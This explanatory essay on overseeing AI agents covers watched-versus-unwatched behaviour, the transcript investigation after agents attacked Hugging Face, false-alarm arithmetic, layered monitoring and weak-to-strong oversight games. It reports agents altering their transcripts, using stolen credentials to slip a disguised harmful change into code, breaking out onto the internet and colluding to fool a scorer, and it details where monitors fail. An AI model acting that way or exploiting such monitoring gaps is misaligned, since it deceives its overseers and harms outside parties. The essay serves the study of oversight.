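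### Watching everything in deployment as well

Monitoring both tests and real use makes them more alike. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, using a system based on the one that monitors Astra's use inside the company. An agent that behaves well only when watched should then behave well for customers too. The overseer could forecast its conduct under the same monitoring without knowing why it behaves well.

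Whether watched behaviour carries over depends on what the agent believes about monitoring, as well as on how much is actually monitored. OpenAI warns that a model may misbehave in deployment because it wrongly thinks nobody is monitoring it. The overseer would still have a record of that model's violations, but not of violations by a model that had found a real gap in the monitoring.

Telling the agent about the monitoring could make it think that it is in a test. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studied models whose conduct depends on oversight, and found that reinforcement learning can strengthen this dependence. Every version trained this way was more likely to call an episode an evaluation if a message said that somebody was watching. A customer's agent might draw the same conclusion and take risks because it thinks the customer's data isn't real.

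Monitoring also doesn't remove the other differences between a test and real use. Real tasks may last longer, involve tools the testers never tried, or affect people who react in unexpected ways. The model that disproved the Erdős conjecture misbehaved while OpenAI was monitoring it.

Monitoring could make the record less representative over time. Developers turn the misconduct they catch into new tests and train models to pass them, and OpenAI notes that this may favour models that misbehave only where monitors won't catch them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has two bad habits, each of which appears in 100 of every million actions. The monitor recognises 90% of cases of the first habit and 5% of the second, so the overseer sees 95 violations per million actions. If training removes only the first habit, the overseer will see 5 violations per million, a fall of about 95%, although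 the actual number will have fallen by only half, from 200 to 100.

An overseer can test whether an agent responds to being watched by recording every session but telling the agent in a random half of them that nobody will review its work. If misconduct is equally common in both halves, the recorded actions are probably a reasonable guide to the unrecorded ones. Ozer and Nti's note about a human auditor was a small, similar experiment. The note's effect varied so much between models that developers would have to repeat the test for each new one. The agent would also have to believe that nobody will review its work, which becomes less likely once it is widely known that the developer monitors everything.

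## Can an overseer take in everything it is shown?

When an agent's every action is monitored, somebody has to read the record. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard reading it can be, even for three skilled researchers with a nearly complete record of a single week and a lot of computing power.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was only 2 million, the whole set would come to about 2 billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish it.

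They therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. One AI agent often managed a tree of others, which searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out a few passages for the researchers to inspect. OpenAI eventually raised the processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, the agents could in principle have read 2.6 billion tokens in under seven minutes.

The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits, or about $300 per transcript, though this includes going over some of the same material more than once for different purposes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so examining all of them this closely would have cost millions of dollars.

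The reading agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Checking it was slow because a message or line of reasoning usually made little sense without a lot of context. The investigators say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

Reading the transcripts one at a time wouldn't have been enough either. To work out what had happened, the investigators had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and 1,200 agents can form 719,400 pairs. Outside OpenAI, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, also examines cases where oversight saturates faster than people can intervene. It adds that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures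 that no single organisation's controls can address.

### Mistakes by the AI readers

One of the investigators' agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for transcripts altered by the attacking agents found 96 but missed several others, including the one from the agent that had started the main message board.

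Some results depended heavily on how the investigators framed the question. One search found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50%. An overseer who received only one of these figures could not tell how different the other was.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how bad the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

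Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, since about one in twenty of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They didn't notice any specific lies, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

They think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but "enough time" could mean decades. In practice, an overseer has to choose between reading everything unreliably and reading a small part carefully. The unreliable reading is good enough for a motive that hundreds of agents wrote about, but much less so for something that happened once.

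### False alarms

An overseer who isn't investigating a known incident has a further problem, which is that nearly everything in the record is harmless. Suppose agents break a rule in one action in 10,000. A monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. In 10 million actions there will be 1,000 violations, of which the monitor catches 900, but it will also flag 99,990 harmless actions. The number of false alarms for each true one is

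$$\frac{f(1-v)}{qv} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9999}{0.9 \times 0.0001} \approx 111$$

where $v$ is the violation rate, $q$ is the share of violations the monitor catches and $f$ is the share of harmless actions it flags. If the agents take 10 million actions a month and a person needs five minutes to check each flag, the company will need about 50 full-time reviewers.

Catching more violations hardly reduces the ratio of false alarms to true ones. A monitor that caught every violation would still raise 100 false alarms for each true one. Reducing the share of harmless actions flagged from 1% to 0.01% would lower the ratio to about 1.1. With the error rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses), there would be about 48 false alarms for each true one.

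An overseer can improve the ratio of true to false alarms by having the monitor judge whole sessions. If each session contains 200 actions and violations are independent, about 2% of sessions will include one. A monitor that caught 90% of those sessions and flagged 1% of the rest would raise about one false alarm for every two true ones. This works only if the monitor can judge a session as a whole. If it judges each action separately and wrongly flags 1% of them, 87% of harmless sessions will contain at least one false alarm.

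A second monitor can also recheck whatever the first one flags. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, people will receive 810 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. But the errors may not be independent, especially if both monitors run on the same model. If the second monitor also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, people would have to check about 50,000 harmless actions.

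### People as reviewers

Studies that compare human and AI reviewers give conflicting results. Claude Code's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did, but Li and colleagues' human reviewers did better than their jury of AI models. Attention may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' reviewers had a small number of cases to study closely, whereas Anthropic's testers had to answer a long series of approval prompts while trying to finish another task.

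In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of an "irony of automation", in which operators of a capable automatic system get so little practice that they are least prepared when it fails. Someone who works with an agent is also trying to finish their own task while they are supposed to judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe.

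People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions are reasonable most of the time, but they fail in the cases an overseer is there to catch. For example, the agent that listed branches on a shared server could have had a sensible plan to tidy up.

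The evidence that these habits do lasting damage to people's skills is weaker than the evidence of a decline within a single session, as in Anthropic's test. Much of the evidence of lasting damage comes from people who used AI to write or to learn something new, and the research on coding agents is still early.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and building in pauses that make them think before approving something. These measures should help a reviewer who has 50 decisions to make in a day, but they can't enable anyone to review 100,000 flags. They also slow the work, so a company that uses agents to save time has a reason to drop the measures.

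### When more detection finds fewer violations

Making a monitor more sensitive in order to miss fewer violations can backfire if the reviewers are already busy. Suppose agents commit 1,000 violations in 10 million actions, and a team can check 1,000 flags a month, which it picks at random.

| | Cautious monitor | Sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 600 | 900 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 1,000 | 99,990 |
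| Share of flags the team can check | 62.5% | 1% |
| Violations the team finds | 375 | 9 |

The team finds more than a third of all violations with the cautious monitor, but less than 1% with the sensitive one. Only the first rate would be enough to deter the agent in the earlier inspection game. The team could avoid much of this drop in detection by starting with the most suspicious flags, provided the monitor ranks them well.

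Jin and colleagues analyse what happens when the offender also adapts. In their model, a regulator chooses how much to invest in detection, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and fines the firm, the firm can stop or pay to redesign what it does so that the regulator has to detect the violation again. Depending on the costs, the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator first catches it, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

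In an invented example, a violation earns the firm 1 a month until the regulator detects it, and a redesign and the fine that follows cost 5 together. If the regulator has a 10% chance of detecting the violation each month, a redesign lasts ten months on average and earns 10, so it is worth the cost. Raising the chance to 15% gives the regulator 50% more cases, but a redesign still earns nearly 7, so the firm carries on and the harm continues. Redesigning stops being profitable only when the chance reaches 20%, because it then earns only the 5 it costs.

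Below this threshold, extra monitoring creates work without reducing harm, which Jin and colleagues call congestion. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, if AI cut the cost of redesign from 5 to 2.5, the regulator would need a 40% chance of detection each month. The researchers add that congestion matters most when there are too few people to review what an AI monitor flags. In that case, reducing false alarms matters as much as detecting more violations.

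Their model is about firms and regulators, but something similar happened at OpenAI in July, when agents found a new way onto the internet within days of staff fixing the weakness that earlier agents had used. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody had penalised those agents, they had no fine to weigh up, and finding another route took them very little effort.

### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

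By October 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all the reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, as well as its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system has several layers:

- Probes look for patterns in a model's activations.
- Reviewer models examine its reasoning and its use of tools.
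- Investigative agents can read a full transcript to understand a sequence of actions and decide whether a person needs to intervene.
- Human responders investigate the alerts that reach them.

This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, since each layer can discard harmless cases before they take up anyone's time. But a layer can also discard real violations. If the three automatic layers work in sequence and each passes on 90% of the violations it receives, about 73% of violations will reach a person. Without figures for how much each layer discards, it is hard to say how well the system balances false alarms against missed violations.

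The system seems fast. In September 2026, a model in training got onto the live internet without permission. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In July, OpenAI had taken 11 days to detect suspicious activity after its agents first reached the internet. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents broke out of their test environment.

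A quick review helps only if the reviewer understands what the alert means. The staff who responded to the June 27 alert traced it to the right agents but still let the run continue. More staff or a faster monitor might not have changed that decision.

Under OpenAI's new rules, work pauses automatically when a problem stays unresolved, according to the security news site CyberScoop. A confused or overloaded team will therefore tend to stop harmless runs rather than let dangerous ones continue. That is safer, but every false alarm may now interrupt expensive research, which gives the company a reason to make its monitors less sensitive.

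### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

All of this relies on AI monitors recognising misconduct by systems that may be more capable than they are. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, Houdini, from getting away with something.

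They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, where the chance that a Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven. Each model had separate ratings for general ability, for playing Guard and for playing Houdini. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a game rises in a straight line with general ability between some minimum and some maximum, and that general ability makes no difference outside that range.

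They also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step succeeds. For each game, they estimated the chain's chance of success, using the best number of steps, when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
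|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

Whether extra steps help depends on how much the game favours the Guard. Suppose a Guard with the same general ability as its opponent is effectively 600 points stronger at the game. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, a single step succeeds 76% of the time, two steps both succeed 83% of the time, and three steps all succeed 82% of the time. With the same gap but a game that favours neither side, the figures are 9%, 6% and 3%. I assume that skill at the game rises point for point with general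 ability and that the steps succeed or fail independently.

A chain of AI overseers therefore works best on tasks where misconduct is already easy to catch. Developers can make some tasks fit this description, for example by requiring an agent to submit work in a form that is easy to check, but they have less control over whether a deletion will destroy something a colleague needs.

The four games also differed in which side benefited more from general ability. In Debate, stronger models made better judges but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than Guards because stronger attackers were more likely to write a fault that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

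The percentages are a poor guide to oversight today. Engels and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier and asked them to play a deceptive role. They tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains. Real overseers may have an easier time in one respect, since the Hugging Face agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But a Guard in these games judged only one short case at a time, while a real monitor has to find a few violations among millions of harmless actions.

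### Checking the monitor

Delegating the reading to an AI monitor solves the problem of volume, but the overseer then has to know how far to trust the monitor. In some ways this is easier than judging thousands of agents, because there is only one monitor and the overseer can test it as often as necessary.

Reading a sample of the actions a monitor has cleared isn't a good way to find rare mistakes. The monitor in the first example clears about 9.9 million actions, of which 100 are violations it missed, or about one in 99,000. A person would have to read almost 300,000 cleared actions, and judge every one correctly, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed violation.

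Planting known violations takes much less work. If the monitor catches 90 out of 100, the overseer can be fairly confident that the monitor's true catch rate for that kind of violation is between about 83% and 94%. The overseer can repeat the test whenever the monitor or the agents change. The overseer can also plant harmless but odd-looking actions to measure false alarms.

But the overseer can only plant kinds of misconduct somebody has thought of. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to test a monitor on hundreds of agents cooperating to fool a scorer. A monitor can also notice an unfamiliar action and still misjudge it, as both AI readers did with the harmful change to Hugging Face's code. The second reader didn't correct the first one's mistake, and the investigators had to recognise it themselves.
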